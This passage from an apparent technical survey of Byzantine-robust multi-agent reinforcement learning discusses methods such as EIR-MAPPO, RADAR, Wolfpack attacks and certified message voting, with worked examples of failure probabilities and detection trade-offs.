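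If the sets of states, actions and beliefs are finite and the Bayesian updates are exact, each full update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so repeated updates converge. With γ = 0.99, it takes at most 69 updates to halve the error.

A deployed agent cannot apply Bayes' rule exactly, because it does not know its partners' policies. EIR-MAPPO, which adapts MAPPO to the ex interim equilibrium, instead trains a recurrent network to estimate the belief from the history. Training repeats these steps:

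1. Choose no attacker with probability 0.5. Otherwise, make one agent Byzantine, with equal probability for each.
2. Run episodes in which each loyal agent acts on its observations and its belief network's output. The attacker also knows the types.
3. Update the attacker's policy to reduce the team's return.
4. In every fifth iteration, or every tenth in the repeated game, also update the loyal agents' policies, the critic and the belief network. The belief network learns from the true types, which the simulator knows.

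The attacker learns faster than the team so that it stays close to the worst response as the team slowly changes. RMA3C does the opposite. Li, Guo and colleagues prove that a two-timescale method converges with probability 1, but the proof requires learning rates that shrink over time and whose ratio tends to 0. It does not cover EIR-MAPPO, which uses constant learning rates and a constant update interval. Li, Guo and colleagues first tried a higher learning rate for the attacker, but this was sometimes unstable and needed extensive tuning.

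The training prior may also make agents too suspicious. In the lifting example, one refusal raises the belief that a partner is Byzantine to 0.89 if the prior is 0.5, but to 0.47 if the prior is 0.1. If real failures are rare, a designer should change the training prior or correct the network's output.

### Results in three environments

Li, Guo and colleagues tested EIR-MAPPO in the repeated game, in Level-Based Foraging with four agents on a 12 × 12 grid, and in a StarCraft battle between four friendly units and three enemies. They trained each team with five random seeds, then froze it and trained a new attacker against each member. This is a stronger test than the RMA3C evaluation, which reused the adversary from training.

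Under these attacks, EIR-MAPPO came close to the maximum reward in each environment, which is 50 in the repeated game, 1.0 in foraging and 20 in StarCraft. It did about as well as a version that received the true types. Without attacks, it performed about as well as MAPPO.

The experiments also included random actions, noisy observations and attackers trained against other algorithms. Averaged over all the attacks, EIR-MAPPO's reward exceeded the baselines' by 5.81% in the repeated game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft. The baselines were MADDPG, M3DDPG, MAPPO, RMAAC and EAR-MAPPO, a version of MAPPO that trains for the ex ante equilibrium.

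When a Byzantine unit moved away in StarCraft, two MADDPG units followed it and left a third to face all three enemies. EAR-MAPPO units sometimes retreated at the right moment but split their fire between two enemies. In one battle, the Byzantine unit advanced as if to help, and two damaged units fell back, exposing another. EIR-MAPPO units concentrated their fire, and healthy units shielded damaged ones.

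These results do not isolate the benefit of inferring types. In the published settings, every MAPPO-based method has an actor without memory, but EIR-MAPPO also has a recurrent belief network. Some of its advantage over EAR-MAPPO may therefore come from memory alone. A fairer baseline would have a recurrent actor of similar size and no training on the types.

The environments also limit what the attacker can do. It cannot shoot its teammates in StarCraft or block their way in foraging, where Li, Guo and colleagues turned collisions off. The repeated game gives a reward in every round, so an attacker gains nothing by waiting. A task whose outcome depends on one moment would be a harder test of the belief network.

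### Do these agents withstand false observations?

Li, Guo and colleagues report that EIR-MAPPO remained robust to adversarial noise in one agent's observations, although it had never trained on such noise. They tested ℓ∞ limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. But in 2025, Li, Mao and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, cited EIR-MAPPO as a method that resists disturbed actions but is vulnerable to disturbed observations.

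The later study makes this remark without a new test of EIR-MAPPO. Its main experiments cover MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO (a related method for teams whose agents differ), and it also trains ERNIE. The finding that robustness to one kind of disturbance often does not carry over to another is a reason to test EIR-MAPPO separately under observation attacks. It does not overturn the 2023 result, which compared EIR-MAPPO with other methods when one agent was corrupted.

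False observations can also make the belief wrong. If an attacker makes A see two refusals when its loyal partner B actually helped, A's belief that B is Byzantine rises to 0.88. If the attacker corrupts every agent's observations, the team may act wrongly even though every member is of the loyal type. The BARDec-POMDP has no type for this situation, so its beliefs cannot represent the cause of the failure.

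### Learning while the attack continues

EIR-MAPPO trains against simulated attackers, and its policies are fixed after deployment. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) instead studies a team that learns from real episodes while under attack. The same agents are Byzantine in every episode, and the learner has no prior over which agents they are.

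In this model, a central controller sees the full state and announces a joint action. The attacker sees it and secretly replaces the actions of the agents it controls. The learner then sees the reward and the next state, but not the actions the agents carried out. Filtering messages would not help, because the harm comes from the actions. The model is easier than a BARDec-POMDP in one respect, since no agent has to act on partial observations.

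Whether randomness helps depends on what the attacker can see. In the repeated game, A's coin tosses guarantee 50 because B must act at the same time. If B could see the result of each toss first, it would choose the wrong reply every round, and the team would earn 0. Sun and Wang prove that a deterministic policy can achieve the best worst-case value against an attacker who sees the plan. The best policy may have to be random if the attacker does not see the plan.

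Let W(πₖ) be the worst-case value of the policy in episode k, and let v* be the highest worst-case value that any policy can achieve. Sun and Wang measure the learner's total shortfall over K episodes, which they call security regret:

Σ ( v* − W(πₖ) )

With mₖ as the expected return under the attack that actually takes place, this separates into two parts:

Σ ( v* − mₖ ) + Σ ( mₖ − W(πₖ) )

The first part is the shortfall in the return the team actually earns. The second, the response gap, is how much further the attacker could have lowered that return. The learner cannot observe this gap.

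An attacker that hides its most harmful behaviour can prevent the team from learning a safe policy, however long the learner collects data. In a one-step example, agent A chooses X or Y, and its partner B is Byzantine. In one possible world, B can reduce the reward to 0 if A chooses X but can do nothing if A chooses Y. In the other, X and Y are swapped. As long as B does no harm, the reward is always 1, so the learner gets identical data in both worlds. In at least one of them, it will therefore choose the vulnerable action in at least half of the episodes on average. Sun and Wang use two such worlds to prove that every algorithm has an expected security regret of at least K/2 over K episodes in the worse one.

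Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Predict the distribution of rewards and next states under each possible policy.
2. Keep the candidate models of the worst case that remain consistent with the data within an error budget.
3. Choose a probability distribution over policies that keeps the possible shortfall small for every remaining candidate.
4. Draw a policy, run it for one episode and update the predictions.

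The algorithm never identifies the Byzantine agents. It learns which plans lead to poor results, whoever is responsible. With H steps per episode, S states and A joint actions, the expected security regret grows at most in proportion to

H² S √(AK)

up to logarithmic factors, plus the expected response gap. If the attacker always does its worst, the gap is 0, and the average shortfall per episode falls roughly as 1/√K. An attacker who causes the greatest possible harm in every episode thus gives the learner the information it needs.

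This guarantee is far from practical use. The third step relies on a solver that finds a nearly optimal distribution, and Sun and Wang do not show that such a solver can run in polynomial time. The constants are so large that, with ten states, ten steps and four joint actions, the bound improves on the trivial limit of HK only after about 84 billion episodes. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

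### Scoring suspects and cutting them off

A designer may want to know which agent has failed so that the team can ignore it or an engineer can repair it. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) tests a detector for this in simulated traffic grids, where each agent controls the lights at one intersection. The agents use BayesG, an existing method that learns which neighbours each agent should listen to. BARD-MARL examines their behaviour after training without changing their policies.

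The detector uses two kinds of evidence. For the first, it sorts all observations into eight clusters and builds a graph for each agent. Each node is a combination of a cluster and an action, and the edges record how often the agent moves from one combination to the next. The graph for a traffic light stuck on one phase, for example, has at most eight nodes. The detector summarises each graph and adds statistics such as the average reward and the frequency of the most common action. The second kind of evidence comes from the probabilities with which BayesG opens communication links.

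An Isolation Forest then scores each agent. This standard method splits the data at random and treats an agent as suspicious if only a few splits separate it from the others. Murimi tests two ways to combine the evidence. V1 averages a score from the graphs with a score from the communication links, while V2 gives all the features to one Isolation Forest.

In the tests, 10%, 20% or 30% of the agents are Byzantine. They repeat one action, receive inverted or noisy observations, or coordinate on the same traffic phase. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), averaged over the three percentages. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen Byzantine agent gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen loyal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The z-score baseline checks only for unusual observations.

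| Agents and detector | Inverted observations | Random noise | Fixed action | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, V1 | 0.752 | 0.530 | 0.364 | 0.392 |
| 25, V2 | 0.636 | 0.488 | 0.592 | 0.607 |
| 25, z-score | 0.620 | 0.511 | 0.337 | 0.380 |
| 100, V1 | 0.388 | 0.411 | 0.742 | 0.721 |
| 100, V2 | 0.571 | 0.541 | 0.905 | 0.889 |
| 100, z-score | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.705 | 0.713 |

None of the three detectors works well in every setting. V2 detects fixed and coordinated actions well among 100 agents, but it is close to chance under random noise. V1 is the best of the three for inverted observations among 25 agents, but among 100 agents it tends to rank loyal agents as more suspicious than Byzantine ones. A designer would have to know the likely attack to choose between them.

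A detector with a high AUC can still flag many loyal agents. With 100 agents, 10% of them Byzantine, V2 reaches an AUC of 0.982 for both fixed and coordinated actions. The detector is given the true percentage and flags that many agents. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged agents that are Byzantine with the share of Byzantine agents that are flagged, is 0.76 for fixed actions. Since ten agents are flagged and ten are Byzantine, the detector finds 7.6 Byzantine agents on average and wrongly flags 2.4 loyal ones. With 25 agents, the best F1 scores at 10% are about 0.5, so roughly half of the flagged agents are loyal.

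A real operator would not know what percentage of agents are Byzantine. In a group of 100 with no Byzantine agents, a detector set for 10% would flag ten loyal ones. The operator could instead set a threshold that flags 76% of Byzantine agents and 2.7% of loyal ones, as in the fixed-action test. But if only one of the 100 agents were Byzantine, almost four in five flagged agents would be loyal.

Murimi also tried cutting the communication links to and from the accused agents. A loyal intersection and its neighbours then stop receiving each other's information, while a Byzantine intersection still controls its own lights. The method did not meet Murimi's preset success criteria across all conditions, and in one test with random noise it made traffic significantly worse. This is consistent with the detection results, since a detector that is close to chance under random noise will mostly cut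 off loyal agents.

Whether to exclude a suspect depends on how much the team loses from each mistake. In the lifting example, excluding a loyal partner loses 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 per interaction, while trusting a Byzantine one loses 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Exclusion is worthwhile only if the suspect is Byzantine with probability above 0.57. The team should therefore act on accusations that are right 76% of the time and ignore those that are right half the time. Exclusion can also make a mistake permanent. About 12% of partners who refuse twice are loyal, and once A works alone, it gets no more evidence that could clear them. A team can avoid this by occasionally giving an excluded partner a task in which a refusal would do little harm.

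## Training agents against simulated Byzantine partners

Li, Guo and colleagues simulated at most one Byzantine partner per episode when they trained EIR-MAPPO. Other methods make every partner hostile, or a random number of them. Methods also differ in how much harm each hostile partner may do and in how its behaviour is generated. Agents trained for very unlikely attacks may perform worse when there is no attack, for little benefit, and agents trained on a narrow range of attacks may fail against others.

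### How many partners are likely to be Byzantine

Suppose an agent has four partners, each Byzantine with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The probability that exactly k of them are Byzantine is

C(4, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁴⁻ᵏ

where C(4, k) is the number of ways to choose k partners out of four. None is Byzantine with probability 0.81, exactly one with 0.17, and two or more with 0.014. All four are Byzantine with a probability of about 6 in a million, or once in 160,000 episodes.

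Failures with a common cause are not independent. If the partners run the same software, one faulty update or stolen password can affect them all. Suppose such an event makes all four Byzantine with probability 0.01, and separate failures are slightly rarer, so that each partner is still Byzantine with probability 0.05 overall. All four are then Byzantine in about one episode out of 100, which is 1,600 times as often as if they failed independently. An operator who records only how often each machine fails cannot distinguish the two cases.

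### M3DDPG

M3DDPG, a variant of MADDPG, assumes that every partner is hostile. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, train each agent to maximise its return while all the others choose the actions that are worst for it at every step. The critic for agent i therefore learns

Q(s, a) = r + γ E[ min over the others' actions of Q(s′, a′) ]

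where agent i's own part of a′ comes from its policy. Finding this minimum exactly would take too much computation, so the algorithm moves each partner's action one small step in the direction that lowers Q fastest:

change in aⱼ = −α ∂Q/∂aⱼ

The step size α is the attack budget. Li, Wu and colleagues warn that a small α leaves the policy far from the true minimax solution, while a large one makes the approximation unreliable and can stop the agents from learning. The method needs only one additional gradient computation. It uses the shifted actions to update the critic and the policy but never executes them in the simulator, so the agents never experience real sabotage.

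In practice, α is tiny, so M3DDPG prepares agents for many hostile partners that each deviate only slightly. Bukharin and colleagues tuned α between 0.00001 and 0.01 for their comparison, and *SAJA* uses 0.001 in an adapted version. In the corridor, suppose robot B's action is its movement in metres per step and the gradient has size 1. With α = 0.01, each action shifts by one centimetre, so after 25 steps B is 25 centimetres from the landmark at 5. An attacker who controls B can drive it to 0 and leave the landmark at 5 uncovered.

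Li, Wu and colleagues report that M3DDPG outperformed the baselines in four environments that mix cooperation and competition. A worst-case assumption is more natural there, since opponents benefit when the agent fails. Even against opponents, M3DDPG's single gradient step may be too weak. *ROMAX* (2021) replaces it with a convex relaxation, which bounds the worst case over a wider range of actions. In one competitive task against several kinds of opponent, MADDPG agents averaged 0.835, M3DDPG agents 0.848 and ROMAX agents 0.892. The gap between MADDPG and M3DDPG is much smaller than the reported spread of about 0.15.

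### Is it over-cautious to assume that all partners are hostile?

*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) criticises M3DDPG's objective as too pessimistic for tasks that are partly or fully cooperative. The probabilities above support this criticism. Suppose a plan that relies on the partners yields a reward of 1 if all four are loyal, 0.5 if exactly one is Byzantine and 0 otherwise, while working alone always yields 0.4. If partners fail independently, relying on them yields 0.90 on average. An agent that assumes they are all hostile works alone and gets 0.4, less than half as much.

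Common causes weaken the criticism only if hostile partners can do serious damage. In the example with a common cause, relying on the partners still earns 0.91 on average. If four hostile partners can also wreck the equipment, for a loss of L, working alone is better on average once L exceeds about 51, compared with about 80,000 when failures are independent. A designer might accept that risk for delivery robots but not for robots that work next to people.

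A shared fault would often affect the agent being trained too, leaving no loyal agent to benefit from the training. M3DDPG's assumption fits best when something separates the agent from all its partners, such as a different manufacturer.

M3DDPG did poorly in experiments by Phan and colleagues, who developed two methods that mix loyal and hostile agents in the same team.

### A fixed or random share of hostile agents

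*Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Phan, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) presents ARTS, the first of these methods. For a team of N agents, ARTS trains N protagonists, which do the task, and N antagonists, which earn the negative of the protagonists' reward. In each episode, R × N randomly chosen antagonists replace the corresponding protagonists, where R is a fixed antagonist ratio, and have full control until the episode ends. Only the antagonists know which agents are on which side.

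Phan, Gabor and colleagues tested ARTS in a simulated factory with a 5 × 5 grid of machines. Each of four or eight agents has to visit machines to complete four tasks and then leave, and agents can block one another on the narrow paths. The score is the share of protagonists that finish within 50 steps. Teams trained without antagonists never scored above 0.5 when at least three quarters of the agents were hostile. Eight agents trained with independent Q-learning at R = 0.75 scored above 0.6 when at least half the agents were hostile. Independent Q-learning never learned the eight-agent task when trained without antagonists, so QMIX is the more informative baseline for that task.

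They also trained single protagonists against teams made up entirely of antagonists. These protagonists improved slightly faster at first, but got much worse after about 3,000 episodes and did poorly in every test. However, in tests with four agents, the antagonists from one version of this training stopped protagonists from finishing 67% of the time, more than any other antagonists did.

A designer rarely knows the right ratio in advance. Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, therefore draw a new ratio between 0 and 1 for every ten episodes. Most central critics need a fixed number of agents, so their method, RADAR, uses the sum from VDN, which can have any number of terms:

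Σ Qᵢ = E[ (protagonists / N) × return ], summed over the protagonists

RADAR trains the antagonists with a second sum that uses the negative of the same quantity. The factor in front of the return keeps episodes with many protagonists from dominating. RADAR stores two policies per agent but uses only one in each episode, so an episode takes about as much computation as in ordinary training. However, the two groups take turns learning, so the protagonists learn from only half of the episodes.

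The published rule rounds up the number of antagonists, so nearly every training episode has at least one. The table shows the effect on a loyal agent with four partners.

| Byzantine partners | Independent failures | With a common cause | M3DDPG training | RADAR training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.2 |
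| 4 | 0.000006 | 0.01 | 1 (small shifts) | 0.1 |

Training on rare cases more often than they occur makes sense, because agents cannot learn from cases they almost never meet. Leaving out the most common case, a fully loyal team, is harder to justify. A designer could reserve some episodes for such teams, as EIR-MAPPO does with half of its episodes.

Phan, Belzner and colleagues tested RADAR in factory tasks with 4 and 16 agents and in two predator–prey tasks, where a predator can make a capture only if another predator is nearby. In some tests they replaced half the team with unfamiliar loyal agents. In others they replaced a quarter, half or three quarters of the team with antagonists. They compared the methods by their lowest scores, and RADAR did best in three of the four tasks. In the smaller predator–prey task, several methods trained without antagonists matched it. With unfamiliar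 loyal partners, RADAR did slightly worse than those methods in three tasks and best in the larger factory. The test antagonists came from fixed-ratio versions of RADAR, which may have favoured it.

M3DDPG came last in every setting. Phan, Belzner and colleagues suggest that agents that assume they must do the task alone rarely earn a reward to learn from. But they did not test MADDPG, the algorithm M3DDPG extends, so the poor results may come from MADDPG rather than from the assumption about partners. MADDPG was designed for continuous actions, and these tasks have discrete ones.

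### An evolving population of attackers

Antagonists in ARTS and RADAR control their agents for the whole episode. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, instead limit the attacker to K attacks per episode. In their method, ROMANCE, each attack makes one agent take the action that its own Q function rates lowest. After K attacks, every agent follows its own policy again. Training alternates between two stages:

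1. Evolve a population of attackers. Favour those that reduce the team's return most, and add a term that rewards attackers for behaving differently from one another.
2. Select some of these attackers and train the team against them.

If the attacker's policy were fixed, the task would be an ordinary Dec-POMDP, as it is with a fixed observation adversary. Convergence guarantees for that case do not extend to an evolving population of attackers. Yuan and colleagues report that ROMANCE was at least as robust as other methods in several StarCraft battles.

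### Attacking the agents that come to help

When an attack affects only one agent, its teammates can learn to protect it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack on those teammates. It works as follows:

1. Use a transformer network to predict the next states, and estimate how much an attack would lower the team's Q value if it began at each of the next 20 steps. Start at a random step, with higher probability for the more harmful ones.
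2. Pick one agent at random and force the action that lowers the team's Q value most.
3. Calculate how a learning update in response to this loss would change the other agents' Q functions. Select the m agents whose preferences among actions would change most, since they are the most likely to help.
4. Force harmful actions on those m agents for the next three steps.

The attacker can do this once or twice per battle, depending on the map, so it interferes in four or eight steps. But it can replace several agents' actions in a single step. With m = 3, one Wolfpack attack can replace 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 actions over four steps, whereas an attacker that targets one agent at a time can replace only four.

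Lee and colleagues propose a defence called WALL, which trains a team against Wolfpack attacks, here with QMIX. They compared the WALL team with six others in six StarCraft battles, with five random seeds each. All the teams started from an ordinary QMIX policy. RARL trains against one learned attacker, RAP trains against attackers drawn at random from a population, and ERNIE trains with a smoothness penalty. The table gives average win rates in per cent.

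| Training | No attack | Random actions | ROMANCE's attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random actions | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| RARL | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| RAP | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| ERNIE | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

ROMANCE withstood its own kind of attacker well but lost 28 percentage points more against Wolfpack. In a battle between two groups of eight marines, it won 90.9% of the time against its own attackers and 28.6% against Wolfpack. WALL won 83.6% of the time against Wolfpack in the same battle.

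When Lee and colleagues chose the helpers and the timing at random, the attack did less harm, so the larger number of replaced actions doesn't fully explain the damage. Teams that trained against this random version were also less robust.

WALL leads under Wolfpack partly because it was the only team trained on that attack. Its results against random actions and ROMANCE's attackers are better evidence of general robustness. Lee and colleagues trained the attackers on separate seeds rather than against each finished team, so worst-case win rates may be lower than those reported. The ROMANCE results also come from a competing group. Both methods still serve as baselines, for example in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

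Independent faults would rarely resemble a Wolfpack attack. If each of eight agents has a 0.05 probability of failing in an episode, four or more fail together in about one episode out of 2,700. Wolfpack is more relevant to systems where a single intruder could reach multiple agents over a network.

### Why populations help and what they cost

Suppose a Byzantine robot can disrupt a joint lift by letting go or by pushing. If its partners stand close to the load, they succeed with probability 0.9 when the robot lets go but 0.2 when it pushes. If they stand further back, these probabilities are reversed. A position in between gives 0.7 in both cases. Partners that train only against a robot that lets go learn to stand close. If a single attacker keeps adapting, it switches to pushing, the partners step back, and the attacker switches again. Against an equal mixture of both attacks, standing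 close or far back succeeds with probability 0.55, compared with 0.7 for the position in between, so the partners learn to stand there.

The StarCraft results support the same conclusion. RAP did better than RARL in every column of the table, although the differences were often small compared with the variation between seeds. ROMANCE, whose population is deliberately diverse, did better still, and its advantage was clearest against its own attackers.

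However, training against a population of attackers protects a team only against attacks that resemble theirs. All of ROMANCE's attackers target one agent at a time, so the team never learns what to do when the teammates helping that agent fail too. Against Wolfpack, it did no better than the team trained on random actions. Variety can also matter more than the strength of each attack. Lee and colleagues found that WALL was generally more robust when the first victim was chosen at random than when it was always the most damaging choice. Attacking too many agents at once can prevent learning. In the eight-marine battle, m = 3 worked best and m = 4 made the team worse.

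A population of attackers takes more computation because the designer must train and evaluate each one. With 20 attackers and ten test episodes each, one generation requires 200 episodes before the team trains, and 100 generations require 20,000. A designer with less computing power could start with random actions, which need no trained attacker. In the StarCraft tests, training with random actions raised QMIX's win rate against Wolfpack from 39.4% to 63.5% without reducing its clean performance.

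### Teams that stop relying on their partners

An agent can become robust to hostile partners by ignoring all partners. In the factory, ARTS's protagonists learned to avoid every other agent because they could not tell which ones were hostile. With eight agents, those trained at R = 0.75 finished less often when their partners came from ordinary cooperative training. Avoidance does little harm in the factory, where the others mostly need to stay out of the way, but an agent that avoids everyone cannot lift a heavy object with a partner. EIR-MAPPO offers an alternative because its agents form beliefs about their partners' types, so an agent can rely on a partner until it has evidence that the partner is hostile.

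A tester can detect this problem by replacing one partner with an agent that does nothing. Consider three teams with these invented returns:

| Team | Loyal partner | Idle partner | Byzantine partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Robust and cooperative | 97 | 65 | 60 |
| Robust but self-reliant | 58 | 57 | 55 |

A loyal partner adds just one point to the self-reliant team's return, compared with 32 for the cooperative team. The self-reliant team also loses only three points to a Byzantine partner, so it looks the most robust if the tester reports only the loss under attack. The tester should therefore report all three returns, and compare the first with that of an ordinary team.

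This test works only if the task requires cooperation, because if one agent can do the whole job, even a cooperative team may lose little when a partner is idle. In Level-Based Foraging, the tester can use items that no agent can lift alone and count how many the team collects. The tester should also try unfamiliar loyal partners, as Phan, Belzner and colleagues did, because a team may cooperate well only with the partners it trained with.

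WALL shows no obvious sign of self-reliance. In one battle that Lee and colleagues examined step by step, the agents not under attack moved to protect those that were, and the team won. WALL's clean win rate of 99.4% is weaker evidence, because ordinary QMIX already wins 98.7% of these battles and a team could cooperate somewhat less and still win.

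## Using messages from partners who may send false ones

A Byzantine partner can do harm through its messages as well as its actions. An agent that ignores all messages can't be misled by them, but it also loses the information its loyal partners send. An agent with several partners can instead compare their messages and act on what most of them support, even if it never finds out who is lying.

The right method depends on how the team uses the messages. Trained agents use them to choose their next actions. Agents that are still learning may exchange value estimates, and a false estimate can affect the policies they learn.

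### Voting over small subsets of messages

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, introduced the Ablated Message Ensemble (AME) to protect trained teams. At each step, an agent receives M messages, one from each partner, and an attacker may replace up to F of them with anything. The agent does not know which ones are false. AME works as follows:

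1. Train a policy that acts on the agent's own history and a random subset of k messages, with a new subset at every step. This training needs no attacker and works with any reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. After training, run the policy once on every possible subset of k messages.
3. Take the action that the most subsets suggest. If actions are continuous, take the median of each component instead.

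Only one network needs training. With nine messages and k = 2, the agent runs it 36 times per step.

The defence relies on most subsets being clean, meaning that they contain no false message. The share of clean subsets is

C(M − F, k) / C(M, k)

where C(M, k) counts the subsets of k messages. If two of nine messages are false, a subset of two is clean with probability 7/9 × 6/8, or 58%. The table gives the share of clean subsets for nine messages.

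| False messages | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 78% | 67% | 56% |
| 2 | 78% | 58% | 42% | 28% |
| 3 | 67% | 42% | 24% | 12% |
| 4 | 56% | 28% | 12% | 4% |

For continuous actions, Sun and colleagues require more than 50% of the possible subsets of k messages to contain no false messages. If two of nine messages are false, the largest k that meets this condition is two. If five of nine are false, even k = 1 fails, so the method assumes that fewer than half of the messages are false. A smaller k tolerates more false messages but gives the policy less information for each suggested action, so Sun and colleagues use the largest k that meets the condition.

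For discrete actions, the agent checks the votes at every step. The winning action must have more votes than there are subsets with a false message:

votes > C(M, k) − C(M − F, k)

With nine messages, two of them false, and k = 2, the right-hand side is 36 − 21 = 15, so an action with 16 votes must have at least one from a clean subset. The agent can check this without knowing which messages are false, as long as it has a correct upper limit on their number.

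The check can fail even when most subsets are clean. Suppose the 21 clean subsets split 12 to 9 between two actions, and the attacker makes the other 15 vote for a third. The third action gets the most votes, but 15 is too few to pass the check. A designer could have the agent ignore its messages whenever the check fails.

### What the vote guarantees

When the check succeeds, the agent always takes an action that the trained policy would choose on some clean subset, meaning one with only true messages, but few clean subsets may support that action. Suppose 15 clean subsets suggest action X, five suggest Y and one suggests Z. If the attacker gets all 15 other subsets to vote for Z, then Z wins by 16 votes to 15 and passes the check, although 20 of the 21 clean subsets suggested something else. If at least 19 clean subsets suggest the same action, the attacker cannot make another action win.

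The guarantee on reward has the same weakness. If the check succeeds at every step, the agent's total reward is at least the lowest that the trained policy could get without an attack, whichever subsets it randomly chose. Suppose that, at each of ten steps, one of the 36 subsets of true messages suggests a wrong turn. Without an attack, a policy that acts on one random subset per step makes 0.28 wrong turns per episode on average, but the guarantee is based on the worst case, in which it makes ten.

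For continuous actions, each component of the median lies between the lowest and highest values that clean subsets produce. Sun and colleagues give the example of a car: if clean subsets produce speeds of 40 and 50 miles per hour, 45 is also safe. The same reasoning can fail for steering. If some clean subsets produce a turn to the left of an obstacle and others a turn to the right, false messages can move the median to the middle, and the car hits the obstacle. The reward guarantee for continuous actions also subtracts a constant that depends on the environment and is smaller when the dynamics are smooth and the clean subsets agree.

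AME also assumes that several partners can supply similar information. In the two-agent exchange task, only the partner knows an agent's target, so the agent receives one message and has nothing to compare it with. The guarantee covers only messages, so a Byzantine partner can still block a corridor or drop a load. The guarantee also assumes that the agent's own observations are correct.

### Results with false messages

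Sun and colleagues tested AME in two simulated tasks. In FoodCollector, nine agents with short-range sensors search for food of their own colour and share what they see. In InventoryManager, ten distributors stock three products for 300 buyers and share the demand they observe. The attacker falsified one, two or three of the messages to a single agent. It sent random or rearranged messages, or used reinforcement learning to find the most harmful ones.

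The AME agents used k = 2 and earned significantly more under attack than two kinds of PPO agent, one trained normally and the other trained against two learned attackers. The PPO agents lost much of their reward, and under strong attacks they sometimes did worse than agents that never communicated. Adversarial training did not help because the agents could not adapt to arbitrary changes in several messages. AME's guarantee does not cover the tests with three false messages, because only 42% of message pairs contain no false message when there are nine messages, and 36% when there are eight.

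AME is hard to use in larger teams because the number of subsets grows quickly. With 100 messages and k = 5, there are about 75 million subsets. Sun and colleagues therefore also let the agent vote over D random subsets, but the guarantee then holds only with some probability. With two false messages out of nine and k = 2, a single random subset contains no false messages with probability 0.58, and most of five random subsets contain none with probability 0.66. The risk accumulates over an episode. If each step is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, all 100 steps are safe with probability 0.37.

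In the experiments, AME usually worked well even with D = 1, where the agent acts on one random subset of messages without a vote. Much of the measured robustness may therefore come from training on small subsets rather than from the majority rule that the certificate depends on.

### Small changes to every message

CroMAC, a method from *Robust Multi-Agent Communication via Multi-View Message Certification* (Yuan, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), protects against a different attacker, who may alter every message, but only slightly. It treats each message as a partial view of the state and combines them into one internal representation. It then uses this representation to compute a lower bound on each action's Q value over a permitted range of changes. The agent uses these bounds to choose an action that still looks good in the worst case.

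Neither guarantee covers every attack that the other covers. If an attacker shifts all nine messages by 0.1, every subset contains false messages and AME guarantees nothing, however small the effect. If the attacker replaces one message entirely, AME's guarantee can still hold, but the change may be far outside CroMAC's limit. CroMAC therefore suits noise that affects a whole radio channel, while AME suits a few hijacked senders. CroMAC's bounds are on the network's estimates of Q, which may be wrong.

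### Choosing which messages to attack

Testers often falsify messages at random, but an attacker who knows the network can choose more effective messages to falsify. *Finding the Weakest Link* ranks messages by how strongly they influence the receiving agent. The attacker computes the gradient of a loss with respect to every entry of every message, sums the absolute values for each message and alters the messages with the highest sums. It uses the same sums to choose which agent to attack and when.

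A standard attack loss makes the agent's current action less likely, but the agent may then choose another action that is almost as good. The paper therefore proposes a loss that pushes the agent towards the action it rates lowest. Because that action may be hard to induce, the paper also proposes a second loss that gives more weight to worse actions without targeting only the worst one.

In almost every scenario across navigation, predator–prey and traffic tasks, attacking the highest-ranked messages did about as much harm as attacking random ones, or more. The new methods for choosing messages, agents, moments and losses made attacks more effective in half of the 30 scenarios. Testing a team only with attacks on random messages may therefore overestimate its robustness.

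An attacker cannot break AME's certificate by choosing messages carefully, because the count covers every possible set of F false messages. Careful choice can matter when the agent votes over only some of the subsets or when the clean subsets disagree. An attacker who can choose when to act can wait for a step where the vote is close. Designers should therefore report how often the check succeeds under attack, especially at the steps that most affect the reward.

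Targeted attacks are a particular concern for teams that learn whom to talk to. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the communication in one such method, T2MAC. If the information an agent needs comes through one channel, most subsets of its messages omit that information, so AME's vote is of little use.

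Their method, DMAC, trains an adversary to block important channels. The adversary is rewarded when the team's reward falls and penalised for each channel it blocks, so it learns to pick the few that matter most. The team then retrains its communication policy against this adversary and learns to use other channels as well. Ma and colleagues tested DMAC with two communication methods, T2MAC and I2C, in four tasks. Against learned attacks, they report that DMAC improved robustness over two earlier defences by 48% to 82% with T2MAC and by 54% to 99% with I2C. DMAC also did best without attacks. This training does not replace a defence such as AME, because a false message can mislead the team, while blocking a channel only removes information.

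### Sharing estimates while learning

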